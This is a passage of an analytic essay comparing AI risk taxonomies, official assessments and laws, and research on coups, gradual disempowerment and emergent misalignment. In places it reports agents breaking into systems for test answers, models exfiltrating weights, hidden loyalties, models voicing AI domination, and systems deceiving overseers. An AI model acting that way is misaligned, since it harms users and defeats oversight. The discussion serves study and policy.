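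Repetition also inflates the numbers. All three of Weidinger's taxonomies are in the repository, so a risk that appears in all of them can be counted three times. The repository also includes literature reviews, which take their risks from other papers.

One of these reviews is *A Taxonomy of Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI*, by repository co-author Risto Uuk and colleagues. It draws on 86 papers about large-scale threats to whole societies or economies and groups the risks into 13 categories, from environmental harm and discrimination to loss of control. It lists the sources that contribute to these risks separately, which avoids some of the mixing of causes and effects in the repository's domains. Slattery and colleagues found that the review touched on 18 of their 24 subdomains, including the welfare of AI systems, which only one other framework covered. This breadth is useful for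 finding gaps, but neither merging papers into categories nor counting entries shows which category is the most dangerous.

The Hugging Face attack is an example of a danger that few authors had listed. Slattery and colleagues count a product as deployed once end users, and not just developers, are using it. The attack came from experimental models during an evaluation, so it happened before deployment. If the agents were trying to get the test answers and expected the break-in to help, the attack was also intentional in the repository's sense. Fewer than 2 percent of the repository's entries describe risks that an AI causes intentionally before deployment.

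Reported incidents differ from the repository's entries. The AI Incident Database has 988 incidents labeled using the same three questions. According to these labels, AI caused 71 percent of the incidents and humans caused 28 percent, and 97 percent occurred after deployment. Even excluding unclear cases, AI is the cause in a larger share of the incidents (71 percent) than of the repository's entries (about 53 percent).

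This doesn't prove that the taxonomies understate AI as a cause. Software assigned the incident labels and may have named the AI system whenever a news story did. The incident data also comes from public reports, which probably miss much of what happens inside companies, and it can't include catastrophes that haven't happened yet.

Slattery and colleagues acknowledge that the right balance of attention depends on how frequent and severe the risks are. Yet they suggest that regulators might use training requirements for the 37 percent of risks attributed to human decisions (38 percent in their table) and technical standards for the 42 percent attributed to AI. These shares are not even a rough guide to policy. More than half of the human-caused entries are intentional, and training is unlikely to stop someone who sets out to commit fraud. In a later Delphi study, experts were asked directly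 about the likelihood and severity of risks in the repository's subdomains, and could revise their answers after seeing those of others.

### The ethics and safety literatures

Researchers who study discrimination and those who study loss of control mostly write for different audiences. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2026) compares 1,775 papers on AI ethics with 1,780 on AI safety. The ethics papers came from two large conferences, and the safety papers from an earlier collection, 35 laboratories and individual researchers. The similar totals reflect the choice of sources, so they don't show that the fields are equally large.

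Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh had an AI model, GPT-6 Luna, score each ethics and safety paper from 1 to 4 on how seriously it engaged with the other field and how far it combined the two fields' ideas. A score below 3 counted as low. They classed the 95.4 percent of papers that scored low on both measures as "disengagement". Of the other 163 papers, 72 combined topics from both fields without much discussion of their disagreements, 59 brought the fields together while discussing those disagreements, and 32 mainly attacked the other side. Attacks made up 1.5 percent of ethics papers and 0.3 percent of safety papers.

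The 95.4 percent figure is less serious than it sounds. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh describe disengagement as a deliberate refusal to discuss the tensions between the fields, but their scores don't distinguish a refusal from a paper on another subject. Someone who studies how robots handle noisy sensors has little reason to discuss hiring discrimination. The scores are also uncertain. When the two researchers rated 272 papers themselves, their agreement with the model was only moderate for engagement (Cohen's kappa of 0.48) and lower for integration (0.38). Agreement rose to 0.68 and 0.62 after they read the model's reasons and changed some of their own ratings, so the higher values don't measure independent agreement.

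The study is more informative about what the fields have in common. Researchers in both worry that people can't understand how AI systems reach their decisions, that benchmarks don't measure what they should, and that governance is too weak. Ethics researchers want to explain a decision to the person it affects, while safety researchers more often examine a model's internal workings to monitor or control it. The fields hardly overlap on some subjects. Distinctive words about racial disparity and facial recognition appeared only in the ethics papers, and those about catastrophic risk and hidden "backdoors" in models only in the safety papers.

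The fields interact most directly over human values. About a quarter of the 59 bridging papers and more than a third of the 32 confrontational ones dealt with methods for teaching AI systems what people want, compared with about 10 percent of disengaged papers. The bridging papers often applied a safety technique to an ethical question, such as whose values a model should follow. The critics doubted that developers could combine conflicting values into a single target.

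### Shared causes and limited attention

Present harms and catastrophic risks share some causes. A hiring model that copies past prejudice and an agent that breaks into another company's systems for test answers may both be doing well on a badly chosen objective. Unfair decisions and hidden aims are both harder to detect if nobody can see how a model works. Competition can also lead developers to release a model before anyone has tested it properly for either problem. Some researchers also argue that smaller harms could slowly accumulate into a catastrophe.

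Harms with the same cause may need different remedies. Better hiring records would make the recruitment model fairer, and isolating the agent would help keep it inside its test environment, but neither remedy would solve the other problem. Some remedies also conflict. Weidinger and colleagues warn that measures against toxic language can make a model work less well for some social groups, so making a chatbot safer for most people may make it less useful to people who already face discrimination.

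Outside audits are more promising because an independent auditor could look for both discrimination and hidden aims. But Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh found that, among papers meant to connect AI safety and AI ethics, only one of the 21 from ethics discussed public oversight, including audits and incident reports, compared with 13 of the 38 from safety.

Some ethics researchers argue that talk of future existential threats distracts people from harms that AI already causes. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh see a struggle over funding and public attention, but they studied the content of papers and measured neither funding nor attention. Testing the claim would require finding out whether funding for work on discrimination fell when funding for work on catastrophic risk rose, or whether both grew as concern about AI grew. Competition is easier to see when resources are fixed. For example, an audit team with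 two weeks to examine a model may have time to test it thoroughly for unfair decisions or for hidden aims, but not for both.

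## Risk categories in official assessments and laws

Governments increasingly influence which dangers auditors and developers look for. Some commission non-binding assessments that summarize the evidence, while others pass laws that penalize companies for ignoring particular dangers.

### Malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks

The best-known assessment goes back to the 2023 AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in Britain, where world leaders asked for a shared account of the evidence. In its second edition, the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) sort risks by the mechanism that produces the harm:

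| Category | How the harm arises | What the 2026 edition covers |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious use | Someone deliberately uses AI to cause harm | Fake content and crime, manipulation, cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons |
| Malfunctions | A system fails or behaves in an unexpected and harmful way | Unreliability, loss of control |
| Systemic risks | Many people and companies use AI across society | Effects on jobs, effects on human autonomy |

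Misalignment falls mainly under loss of control, in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control with no clear way to regain it, and has no heading of its own. This puts an agent that resists being shut down in the same category as a chatbot that invents a court case. Google DeepMind's scheme would separate the two, because better information might prevent the chatbot's error but wouldn't stop the agent from resisting.

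Apollo Research's *The Loss of Control Playbook* points out that the term "loss of control" appears in American bills and European rules although policymakers have no shared understanding of what it means. Tsinghua CISS's *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part II)* (2025) found no established definition in Chinese writing on AI either. It distinguishes between a machine that no longer runs according to set rules or people's wishes and one that people can no longer operate or manage. The first is close to misalignment, and it can occur without the second, since people can often switch off a system that is pursuing the wrong aim.

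AI companions, which are chatbots people use as friends or partners, fit all three categories. Bengio and colleagues discuss them under human autonomy, a systemic risk, because a small share of their tens of millions of users show signs of growing lonelier. A swindler could also misuse the same software to fake a romance, and a companion that encourages a user's delusions because its training rewarded agreement is malfunctioning.

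The 2025 edition had the same three categories but covered more in them, including bias, privacy, copyright and environmental damage. The 2026 edition narrowed the scope to "emerging risks" at the frontier of AI capabilities, partly because a new United Nations panel would examine the broader effects. Bias is less prominent in the 2026 table of contents because of this change in scope, not because it had become less of a problem.

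The 2026 edition does not list competition between developers among the risks, though Hendrycks and colleagues made it one of their four categories. It appears in the chapter on managing risks, as a pressure to put speed ahead of caution. That is a reasonable place for a risk factor, but an official who read only the chapter on risks would miss it.

### The United Nations, China and the United States

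In its preliminary report, the UN's 40-member Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) organizes its findings by the part of life that AI affects, including the economy, security and the environment, human rights and democracy, and culture and child safety. Yoshua Bengio co-chairs the panel and also chairs the *International AI Safety Report*, so the two reports' categories probably differ more because of their purposes than because of any dispute over the evidence.

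The panel lists misalignment under security and the environment. It defines misalignment as AI behavior that diverges from human goals and values, and includes bias, deception, loss of control and sycophancy, a chatbot's habit of telling users what they want to hear. The harms covered by this wide definition appear throughout the document. The panel calls sycophancy an alignment failure, but describes the deaths linked to it in a chapter on how AI can erode people's shared sense of reality, and it discusses bias again under human rights. A health or justice ministry can easily find the harms it is responsible for, but an engineer who wants to know how many of them come from training systems on the wrong objective has to collect the cases from several chapters.

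The panel covers structural risk more directly than Bengio and colleagues do. It warns of a race to the bottom between companies and between countries, and of agents that fail to coordinate, come into conflict or collude. In September 2026 it published *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, a brief on the Hugging Face attack.

China's AI Safety Governance Framework sorts risks by how far they are from the technology. The first version, which the standards committee TC260 released in 2024, had two categories: risks inherent in the technology and risks from applying it. According to SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*, the September 2025 version added a third category, "derivative" risks, which covers the wider effects of large-scale use on society and the environment.

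| Category | Examples |
|---|---|
| Inherent | Biased training data, decisions that nobody can explain |
| Application | Deepfake scams, help with nuclear or biochemical weapons |
| Derivative | Job losses, energy use, an AI that becomes self-aware and escapes human control |

The examples come from Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks*. The last one is surprising because the framework treats loss of control as a distant consequence of using AI, like unemployment, while Bengio and colleagues treat it as a fault in the system. The framework still treats the risk as serious. Sheehan and Singer, two analysts at the Carnegie Endowment, report in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (2025) that human control comes first in a new appendix of principles, and that the proposed countermeasures include "circuit breakers" for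 extreme situations. They add that for the Communist Party, an AI beyond human control would also be beyond the party's control.

The framework also grades risks on five levels, from low to extremely serious, based on how intelligent the system is, what people use it for and how widely they use it. A highly capable agent that ran a national power grid would rank high on all three, whether the danger came from a hacker, a software error or the agent's own aims. A regulator can use the grade to decide how much caution to demand, but not to work out which precautions would work. The framework covers precautions separately by pairing individual risks with technical measures, such as keeping sensitive weapons data out of a model's training data.

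The AI Risk Management Framework, published in 2023 by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), groups harms by who or what suffers them: people, organizations or wider ecosystems such as the financial system and the natural environment. A 2024 supplement on generative AI lists twelve risks, including help with weapons, false statements, harmful bias and infringement of intellectual property. Misalignment is not one of the twelve, and the supplement leaves out speculative risks from more advanced future systems. The main framework recommends that organizations be able to shut down a system whose results are inconsistent with its intended use, which would apply to a misaligned agent as well as to an ordinary malfunction.

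Neither the Chinese framework nor NIST's is binding. An organization can read either one, disagree with its categories and carry on as before.

### Europe's four named risks

The EU's AI Act binds companies, and it uses "systemic risk" in a different sense from the *International AI Safety Report*. In the Act, the term means large-scale harm specific to the capabilities of the most advanced general-purpose models, however the harm comes about. If a terrorist used a chatbot to design a virus, this would count as malicious use in the report but as a systemic risk under the Act. Mass unemployment is a systemic risk in the report, but to treat it as one under the Act, a European regulator would have to show that it was specific to those models' capabilities.

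Developers of general-purpose AI (GPAI) can meet the Act's requirements by following the European Commission's voluntary *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025). According to CSET, developers who follow the code must always assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; loss of control; offensive cyber capabilities; and harmful manipulation. The law firm Gilbert + Tobin notes that early drafts also included infringements of fundamental rights. The final version instead lists fundamental rights among the broader subjects that developers should consider when they look for further risks.

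The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* of the code turns this list into a procedure. Before selling a model, a developer identifies its systemic risks, analyzes each one and decides whether the risks are acceptable. If they aren't, the developer adds safeguards and repeats the process. A company that signed the code would break it by never testing for loss of control, or by releasing a model that exceeded the limits in the company's own safety framework. Because companies write those limits themselves, a model that exceeds a cautious company's limits could be within those of a less cautious one.

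The European scheme treats loss of control as an outcome and misalignment as one of its causes. The evaluation group METR lists misalignment as a source of loss of control in *Safety and Security Framework* (2025), a sample company policy adapted from the code. The code defines deception as model behavior that systematically produces "false beliefs in others", including when a model detects a test and deliberately does badly. Under this definition, a regulator who shows a consistent pattern of misleading behavior does not also have to prove that the model intended it.

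The code's reporting rules work in a similar way. A developer has five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach, including any case in which a model's weights leave secure storage. The deadline is the same whether a thief took the weights (misuse) or the model copied itself out (misalignment). The first report must describe the chain of events as far as the developer knows it, but a root-cause analysis can wait for a later report. The final report is due within 60 days after the developer has resolved the incident. Under the code, reporting an incident is not an admission of wrongdoing.

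### Deaths, damage and crimes in American state law

California's SB 53, which became law in 2025, defines a catastrophic risk mainly by the size of the harm. It is a "foreseeable and material risk" that a developer's most advanced model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. Chin sets the threshold for catastrophe at several million deaths, which is tens of thousands of times higher.

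The model must also have given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, evaded the control of its developer or user, or acted without meaningful human oversight in a way that was either a cyberattack or would have been murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person had done it.

These conditions exclude many cases. Suppose that an AI agent overloads a power line, as in Google DeepMind's example, and 60 people die in the blackout. If the agent bypassed its safeguards to use the line, it evaded control and the case seems to qualify. If it never received the technician's note about the fault, the case probably doesn't qualify, because a person who made the same innocent mistake would not be guilty of murder. If an employee tricked the agent into causing the blackout, the employee would be guilty of a serious crime, but the case may also fall outside the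 definition because the agent was following human orders. A court might read the definition differently. The requirement of a single incident is clearer. If a chatbot gave 60 people fatal medical advice in separate conversations, their deaths would be hard to call one incident.

The version of New York's RAISE Act that legislators passed in June 2025 set the threshold for "critical harm" at 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. Besides weapons, it covered a model that acted without meaningful human intervention and did something that would be a crime requiring "intent, recklessness, or gross negligence" if a person had done it. This included less culpable conduct than California's short list of crimes. If the grid agent had ignored warnings that any competent operator would have heeded, New York's wording might have covered the blackout. That version would also have barred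 developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The governor signed the act in December 2025 on the understanding that amendments would bring it closer to California's law.

The table compares how the documents treat the four sources of risk. The entries for laws cover only the harms those laws define, since other laws may apply to other harms.

| Document | Misuse | Misalignment | Error | Structural risk |
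|---|---|---|---|---|
| *International AI Safety Report 2026* | Covered | Covered, under loss of control | Covered | Partly: effects of wide use |
| UN panel's preliminary report | Covered | Covered, across several domains | Covered | Covered |
| China's Framework 2.0 | Covered | Partly: loss of control | Covered | Partly: social effects |
| NIST guidance (2023 and 2024) | Covered | Partly: general controls | Covered | Partly: harm to ecosystems |
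| EU code of practice | Covered | Covered, under loss of control | Partly: large-scale harm | Absent from the four named risks |
| California's SB 53 | Partly: weapons and some autonomous crimes | Covered if the model evades control | Mostly absent | Absent |
| New York's RAISE Act (June 2025 text) | Partly: weapons and some autonomous crimes | Partly: autonomous crimes | Partly: gross negligence | Absent |

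### Why laws name outcomes and capabilities

A law has to set requirements for someone, and there has to be evidence that can show whether they met them. Before release, a developer can test whether a model gives useful instructions for making a pathogen, but not whether a future customer will be a terrorist. Legislators who worry about terrorists therefore regulate the capability, which the developer controls, and leave the terrorist's intentions to criminal law.

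The intentions of an AI system are even harder to establish. The UN panel warns that there is no reliable way to detect when a model is hiding its abilities or aims, so a law against "misaligned models" would lead to disputes over which models were misaligned, with no sure way to settle them. The American definitions partly avoid this problem by treating an AI system's conduct as if a person had done it. But murder depends on the killer's state of mind, so a court deciding whether an AI agent's conduct would have been murder would still have to ask what the agent knew, or at least what a hypothetical person in its place would have known.

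Capabilities change quickly, which is a disadvantage for laws based on them. The AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 calculations, a figure that is easy to check. The experts who led the drafting of the code's safety chapter assumed that 5 to 15 companies would have to follow these rules. In a statement published with the chapter, they warned that hundreds of models could pass the threshold within a few years, many of them well behind the frontier, and urged the Commission to update it. Laws based on intent would not have this problem, because the meaning of a phrase such as "with intent to kill" does not depend on the technology used.

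Incentives to race are hard to address by testing individual developers, because a race consists of what all of them do. A legislature can still change these incentives without mentioning them, for example by requiring every developer that sells in Europe to test for loss of control. Such a rule has much less effect on a rival that sells only elsewhere, or on a government building AI for its own armed forces.

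## Power concentration, gradual disempowerment and loss of shared knowledge

A government that builds AI for its armed forces could also turn it against its own citizens. Neither California's SB 53 nor the four risks named in Europe's code of practice include this danger, and writing about misuse usually concerns criminals or terrorists outside the organizations that build and run AI. Researchers have proposed additional categories for the concentration of power in a few hands, people's gradual loss of influence, and the loss of knowledge that societies share.

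### Coups without soldiers

Seizing a country requires other people's cooperation. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-Enabled Coups*, point out that even dictators have needed soldiers to follow orders and officials to carry out policies, and that these people can refuse. If AI systems replace them, that check on power disappears.

Suppose a president needs ten commanders to join an illegal seizure of power, and each independently has a 70 percent chance of obeying. The chance that all ten obey is 0.7^10, or about 3 percent. If ten copies of one AI system replace the commanders, they will probably all react the same way, so the president's chance is close to 70 percent. Real officers watch one another and tend to join the side that seems to be winning, so human refusal is a weaker safeguard than the 3 percent figure implies, but copies of a single system provide hardly any safeguard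 of this kind.

A leader could openly insist on AI staff that put loyalty to one person above the law. An executive could also hide such a loyalty in a model once, and every ministry and army unit that installed the model would install the loyalty too. The executive would not need to recruit human conspirators one by one, any of whom might talk. Or a few people at a developer might keep a far more capable model to themselves and use it to plan, hack and design weapons.

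The plotter in these cases may be the developer or the government, which control most safeguards against misuse. A chief executive who planned a coup could switch off the monitoring. Google DeepMind's definition of misuse would not cover this case, because it applies only to uses that the developer opposes. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar therefore want models that refuse to help anyone with a coup, audits for hidden loyalties, and several institutions with access to the strongest models so that they can check one another.

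Sharing access works only if those institutions are really separate. Some governments divide their armed forces among rival commands to make a coup harder. *Compute-Sovereignty Capture* (2026) argues that dividing computing resources in the same way helps only if no single coalition can block every path to recovery. If the army, the courts and the legislature each use a different company's model but all rent their computers from the same cloud provider, whoever controls that provider can disable all three models.

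Power can also concentrate without a coup. Democracies now decline more often through elected leaders weakening the checks on their own power than through coups. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (2026) compares AI systems under different political regimes and finds that choices such as merging large databases, relying too heavily on automation and leaving gaps in oversight recur in all of them. These choices can strengthen authoritarian control even if the AI is neither advanced nor accurate. A safety framework that starts from a model's capabilities would therefore miss many of these systems.

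Power concentration is an outcome that several sources can produce. A president who sends AI soldiers to arrest the legislature is misusing AI. If machines make most workers unnecessary and income goes to the few people who own the machines, power can concentrate without anyone planning it, and the source is structural. The coup argument mainly corrects an assumption about who misuses AI, and a taxonomy can reflect that correction without a new category, as Amodei's does by separating misuse for destruction from misuse for seizing power. A separate heading for power concentration is still useful for setting priorities. The experts in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, for example, rated power centralization separately from weapons and cyberattacks and placed both among the five most severe risks.

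### Losing influence gradually

Jan Kulveit and colleagues argue in *Position* (2025), a paper for a machine learning conference, that the owners of the machines could eventually lose power too. In their view, economies, states and cultures have served people partly because they could not function without them:

| | Why it has served people | What changes when AI does the work |
|---|---|---|
| **Economy** | Companies need workers and customers | Wages fall, and people have less say over what companies produce |
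| **State** | Governments need taxpayers, soldiers and officials | Taxes on AI profits fund the state, which has less reason to represent citizens |
| **Culture** | People create and spread ideas, so ideas that ruin their followers tend to die out | AI creates most of the content, and ideas that harm people can keep spreading |

Each loss makes the others worse. A state that depends on AI profits could also use AI to shape its citizens' beliefs, making it harder for them to organize and demand their influence back. David Duvenaud, one of the paper's authors, told Robert Wiblin in a 2025 interview that this could happen even if every AI system faithfully followed its operators' goals.

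People can keep the right to decide while losing the ability to decide anything important, even if every AI system obeys them. A minister might ask an AI assistant for three versions of a budget and sign the best. If no person understands the tax system well enough to write a fourth without the assistant, the minister's signature matters less each year. *Compute-Sovereignty Capture* describes this narrower case, in which officials still sign but machines determine the options.

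Defenders of the argument use the example of two rival groups to explain the pressure to hand decisions over to AI. Each group asks its AI to make it as powerful as possible, but only one adds the condition that its people must stay in charge. If this condition slows that group down at all, the other pulls ahead. Suppose both start with equal wealth, and keeping humans in charge reduces the growth of a group's wealth from 10 to 8 percent a year. After 50 years, the careful group has 29 percent of their combined wealth. Whether it survives depends on what the richer group can do to it. In a war the careful group might lose everything, but under a legal system that protects property it would still be very rich, though less so than its rival.

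### Would the assistants warn anyone?

Davidson, who co-wrote the coup report, is skeptical. In his rough notes, *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, he argues that people who no longer earn wages could still own companies, have AI invest for them and tax AI systems' earnings. Wealth might become extremely concentrated, but people would still own it.

Davidson's main objection is that a few countries and companies are likely to dominate, and if AI is well aligned, their leaders can ask truthful assistants where current policies will lead. An assistant would warn a president who was about to lose all real power, and the president would have every reason to listen. Davidson expects the leaders to reach agreement because only a few of them would have to agree. He also thinks that a gradual problem gives people time to understand and correct it, and that handing decisions to well-aligned AI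 could turn out very well, because people are often selfish and incompetent. He guesses that a future in which everyone loses power despite aligned AI is ten times less likely than extreme power concentration or a catastrophe caused by misalignment.

Defenders reply that wealth is only as secure as the state that enforces ownership of it. A worker who loses their life savings can still earn a living, but someone who lives entirely on investments has no wage to fall back on, and would have little leverage over a government that did not need workers.

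They answer the point about warnings with the example of climate change, where scientists have warned governments clearly and repeatedly but the response is still too small. A leader may also understand the warning and prefer to be powerful for now. And an assistant that belongs to a ministry might serve the ministry's interests instead of the minister's. British officials still do a great deal in the king's name, though the king has almost no say in it. Critics find this a poor analogy for a quiet loss of power because British kings generally knew what they were losing. Parliament's supporters beheaded Charles I, and its allies later drove out James II.

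Davidson's objection seems strong against the idea that powerful people would lose control without noticing. It is weaker if they are competing, because each may foresee the loss of control and still be unable to prevent it alone. The argument then depends on how many rivals there are and whether they can make a binding agreement, much as it does for two companies racing to build AI.

The two sides also use "aligned" differently. If an aligned assistant does what its user asks, it can help the user win this year's contest without mentioning the effects on the next twenty. If it also looks after the user's long-term interests, the definition rules out much of the problem. Davidson finds the argument most distinctive when it is applied to AI between these standards, meaning AI that flatters its users and plays down distant dangers but does not seek power. He doubts this state would last, because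 people would be using millions of AI systems to improve alignment. 80,000 Hours' *Gradual disempowerment* says it is unsettled how serious the problem is and how it relates to alignment, and Kulveit and colleagues admit that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for preventing it.

Like the production web, the process they describe is a structural risk by the counterfactual test. Chin likewise classifies gradual loss of control as unintentional and caused by many agents. Chin concludes that much of the remedy lies in how society integrates AI and whether people who lose their jobs can still meet their needs.

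Permanent disempowerment, however, is an outcome, and a dictator or a misaligned AI system could bring it about in a week. For Sienicki and Sienicki, it requires that people lose their practical influence over civilization's direction and permanently lack any realistic way to regain it. Disempowered people might still be numerous and prosperous. We therefore can't infer much about disempowerment from the number of jobs AI has taken over without evidence on whether people could reverse the change.

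### Noticing and correcting errors

Societies correct their mistakes when someone notices an error, others check it, and enough of the public believes them to force a change. This process fails if people can't tell a true warning from a false one. In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024), the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh includes damage to this process under "epistemic insecurity". Synthetic content makes public documents harder to verify and can also imitate friends and relatives, whom people normally trust.

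Fake videos can discredit genuine ones even if nobody believes the fakes. Suppose software catches 90 percent of fake videos and wrongly rejects 10 percent of genuine ones. If 10 of every 100 videos of politicians are fake, 1 fake and 81 genuine videos pass, so a video that passes is about 99 percent likely to be genuine. If 90 of every 100 are fake, 9 fakes and 9 genuine videos pass. The software works as well as before, but viewers who see a genuine recording of a minister taking a bribe now have only even odds that it is real, and the minister can plausibly deny it.

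Persuasive AI could weaken the later steps. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg and colleagues (2025) had 19 language models discuss politics with nearly 77,000 people in Britain. Training the models to persuade increased their effect on people's opinions by up to 51 percent. The methods that made the models more persuasive also tended to make their claims less accurate. The experiment measured individual opinions, so it doesn't show whether a country would find it harder to correct a mistake, especially if opposing campaigns used equally persuasive models.

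Dependence on AI is harder to judge, since relying on a good source is usually sensible. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) therefore distinguishes deference from disempowerment. Following an assistant's advice is not harmful in itself, but it becomes harmful if the person ends up with a distorted picture of reality or with value judgments that are not really their own. The study examined 1.5 million conversations with Claude and found a serious potential for such harm in fewer than 1 in 1,000. Even this low rate adds up across hundreds of millions of users. Users also rated the potentially harmful conversations more highly than others, and if people like the answers that mislead them, their complaints will not reveal the problem.

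Newspapers that all check their facts with the same model may miss the same errors, as safeguards built on one model can. *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), by the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC, reports that journalists found at least one significant problem in 45 percent of about 3,000 answers that four assistants gave about the news. Newer models may do better, but users have less reason to check a more reliable assistant.

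Misuse, misalignment, accidents and structural pressures can all damage shared knowledge. A propagandist who floods a country with fakes is misusing AI. A chatbot that flatters users because its training rewarded their approval is misaligned, and one that confuses two politicians has made an error. Competition for attention can push every company toward content that holds an audience, whether or not it is true. Loss of shared knowledge is therefore an outcome, and also a risk factor, because a society that can't agree on what is happening will respond badly to a pandemic, a coup or a misaligned system. Weidinger and colleagues included misinformation as a category in 2021. The newer concern is that a society could lose its ability to correct false beliefs, since it can tolerate many of these beliefs as long as it keeps that ability.

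### Decisive and accumulative catastrophe

Kasirzadeh, whose main argument is about time, thinks most work on existential risk from AI has treated catastrophe as "a single decisive event", as Toby Ord did in *The Precipice*. In the typical decisive scenario, someone creates a superintelligent system with the wrong goal. The system gains access to every important part of society, using each gain to make the next one easier, and nothing is strong enough to stop it.

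In an accumulative catastrophe, many AI systems cause smaller harms that interact and wear down a society's resilience, until some event causes a collapse from which the society can't recover. Kasirzadeh illustrates this with a story set in 2040. Automation has eliminated nearly 40 percent of the jobs that existed before 2025, 0.1 percent of people own over 70 percent of the world's wealth, and governments watch everyone. Hackers then use AI to attack power grids on three continents. Markets crash, people who have seen years of fabricated news don't believe official instructions, and regional conflicts grow into wars.

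The same attack on a healthier society might have caused only a week of severe disruption, but an investigator who looked only at the last step would call this misuse, because hackers attacked the grid. Suppose such an attack has a 10 percent chance of happening each year, and that 1 attack in 1,000 would destroy a resilient society but 1 in 20 would destroy a weakened one. Weakening the society then raises the yearly risk of destruction fiftyfold, from 0.01 percent to 0.5 percent, even though the hackers and their tools haven't changed.

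Many of the older categories and the laws that resemble them apply only when harm soon follows its cause. Google DeepMind's "mistake" follows from a short series of outputs, and SB 53 requires a single incident. Gradual disempowerment fits these definitions even worse than Kasirzadeh's story, which ends with an attack. According to Sienicki and Sienicki, people could lose their influence through slow institutional change without any large disaster, so a regulator waiting for an incident report might never receive one.

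Kasirzadeh considers the objection that civilizations have collapsed before without ending humanity, and replies that today's world is so interconnected that a local crisis can spread everywhere, as COVID-19 did. The pandemic is good evidence that shocks spread quickly, but much weaker evidence that the damage would be permanent, since economies and supply chains largely recovered.

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, criticizes both Kasirzadeh and Kulveit's group for describing only feedback that makes things worse. Jedlička sees little in either account of the ways people organize, strike, vote and change their minds. The criticism is slightly too strong, because Kasirzadeh's diagram of an accumulative catastrophe allows for temporary recoveries. But when citizens in Kasirzadeh's account resist surveillance, they only get more of it, which is one of several possible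 results.

Resistance can also do harm. Jedlička compares expectations about AI to a bank run, in which customers who wrongly believe that a bank is failing withdraw their money and make it fail. If enough people expect AI to make them powerless, the conflict over that expectation could do great damage before any AI system is capable of it. The conflict might also lead to better laws.

Kasirzadeh recommends different institutions for the two kinds of catastrophe. For decisive ones, governments would monitor advanced AI development centrally, as they do with nuclear material. For accumulative ones, separate bodies would monitor the economy, elections, infrastructure and other sectors and share their findings. A bank regulator and an electoral commission might each consider the risk in its own field acceptable, so someone would also need the authority to combine their findings.

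## Cases that combine misuse and misalignment

A single AI company can also overlook a danger by splitting responsibility for it between two teams. If one team screens customers for bad intent and another tests models for unintended aims, the company may address only part of a case that combines misuse and misalignment.

Misuse and misalignment could combine when a misaligned system needs human help. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025), in *Misalignment or misuse?*, expect that until capable robots exist, an AGI that wanted to act on the physical world would use people or remote-controlled machines such as drones. Suppose a system that wants to distract its overseers volunteers a plan to a customer who already hopes to poison a city's water. The company would need to treat this as both misuse and misalignment, because if it only closed the customer's account, the system could look for another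 extremist, and if it only retrained the system, the customer would still have the plan.

The person may also act first. Suppose a general orders a military AI system to seize the capital, and the system complies only because the coup will give it control of the army's networks, which it then keeps. Safeguards against misuse might fail here because the coup serves the system's own goals, so it has no reason to refuse the order. The obvious remedy for misalignment, making the system obey the general, would still let the coup succeed and would keep the general in charge.

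Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar describe coup scenarios in which an insider gives a model a hidden loyalty. Such a model obeys one employee and deceives the rest of the company. Firing the employee leaves the loyalty in every copy of the model. Retraining might remove it, but an employee whom nobody suspects could put it back, so the company has to both examine the model and control who can change its training.

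### Narrow training with wide effects

Someone who trains a model to do one harmful thing may get a model that also misbehaves in ways they did not intend. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests, each answered with code that contained an undisclosed security flaw. They then asked the model questions unrelated to code. On eight selected questions, it gave misaligned answers about 20 percent of the time, including that AI should enslave humans, while the original model gave none. On a wider set of questions the rate was about 6 percent, so the size of the effect depends heavily on the questions asked.

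The effect disappeared when the requests in the training data explained that the insecure code was for a security class, so the flawed code alone was not enough to cause it. The model seems to have learned something general from examples in which an assistant harms its user without saying so.

Turner, Soligo and colleagues (2025), in *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*, produced the same effect by training models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and dangerous sports tips. Their models gave misaligned answers up to 40 percent of the time, and the effect appeared in a model as small as half a billion parameters. Researchers at OpenAI found that training on a few hundred harmless examples was enough to restore good behavior.

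Suppose a criminal trains a company's coding assistant this way to exploit the flaws later. The company would need both to block the criminal, who could otherwise upload the same data again, and to retrain the assistant, which might otherwise give other users dangerous advice. The usual test for misuse, whether a model refuses harmful requests, could miss the problem, because Betley and colleagues' model still refused most of them.

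### Obedient systems and dangerous users

The general's coup is an extreme example of a conflict that Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung call the alignment tradeoff. They use AGI to mean systems that are better than humans at virtually all intellectual work. If such a system is misaligned, it has a reason to seize power, because power is useful for almost any goal. If it is aligned, it pursues the goals of the people it obeys, who may want to dominate everyone else. A dictator can't carry out a long plan with a system that keeps pursuing its own aims, so making the system more obedient lowers the risk that it seizes power but raises the risk that people use it to dominate others.

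They don't think the tradeoff follows from the meaning of "alignment". A system aligned with everyone whose interests matter morally would, in theory, have no victims. Their case for the tradeoff rests on how alignment methods work in practice. Developers commonly train models on people's ratings of their answers, which makes the models more helpful and honest. Someone with different ratings can use the same method to make a model helpful to terrorists. Another method, representation engineering, changes a model's internal activity directly and can make it more or less honest. Anthropic researchers who trained models on AI feedback acknowledged in 2022 that their technique also made it easier to train "pernicious systems".

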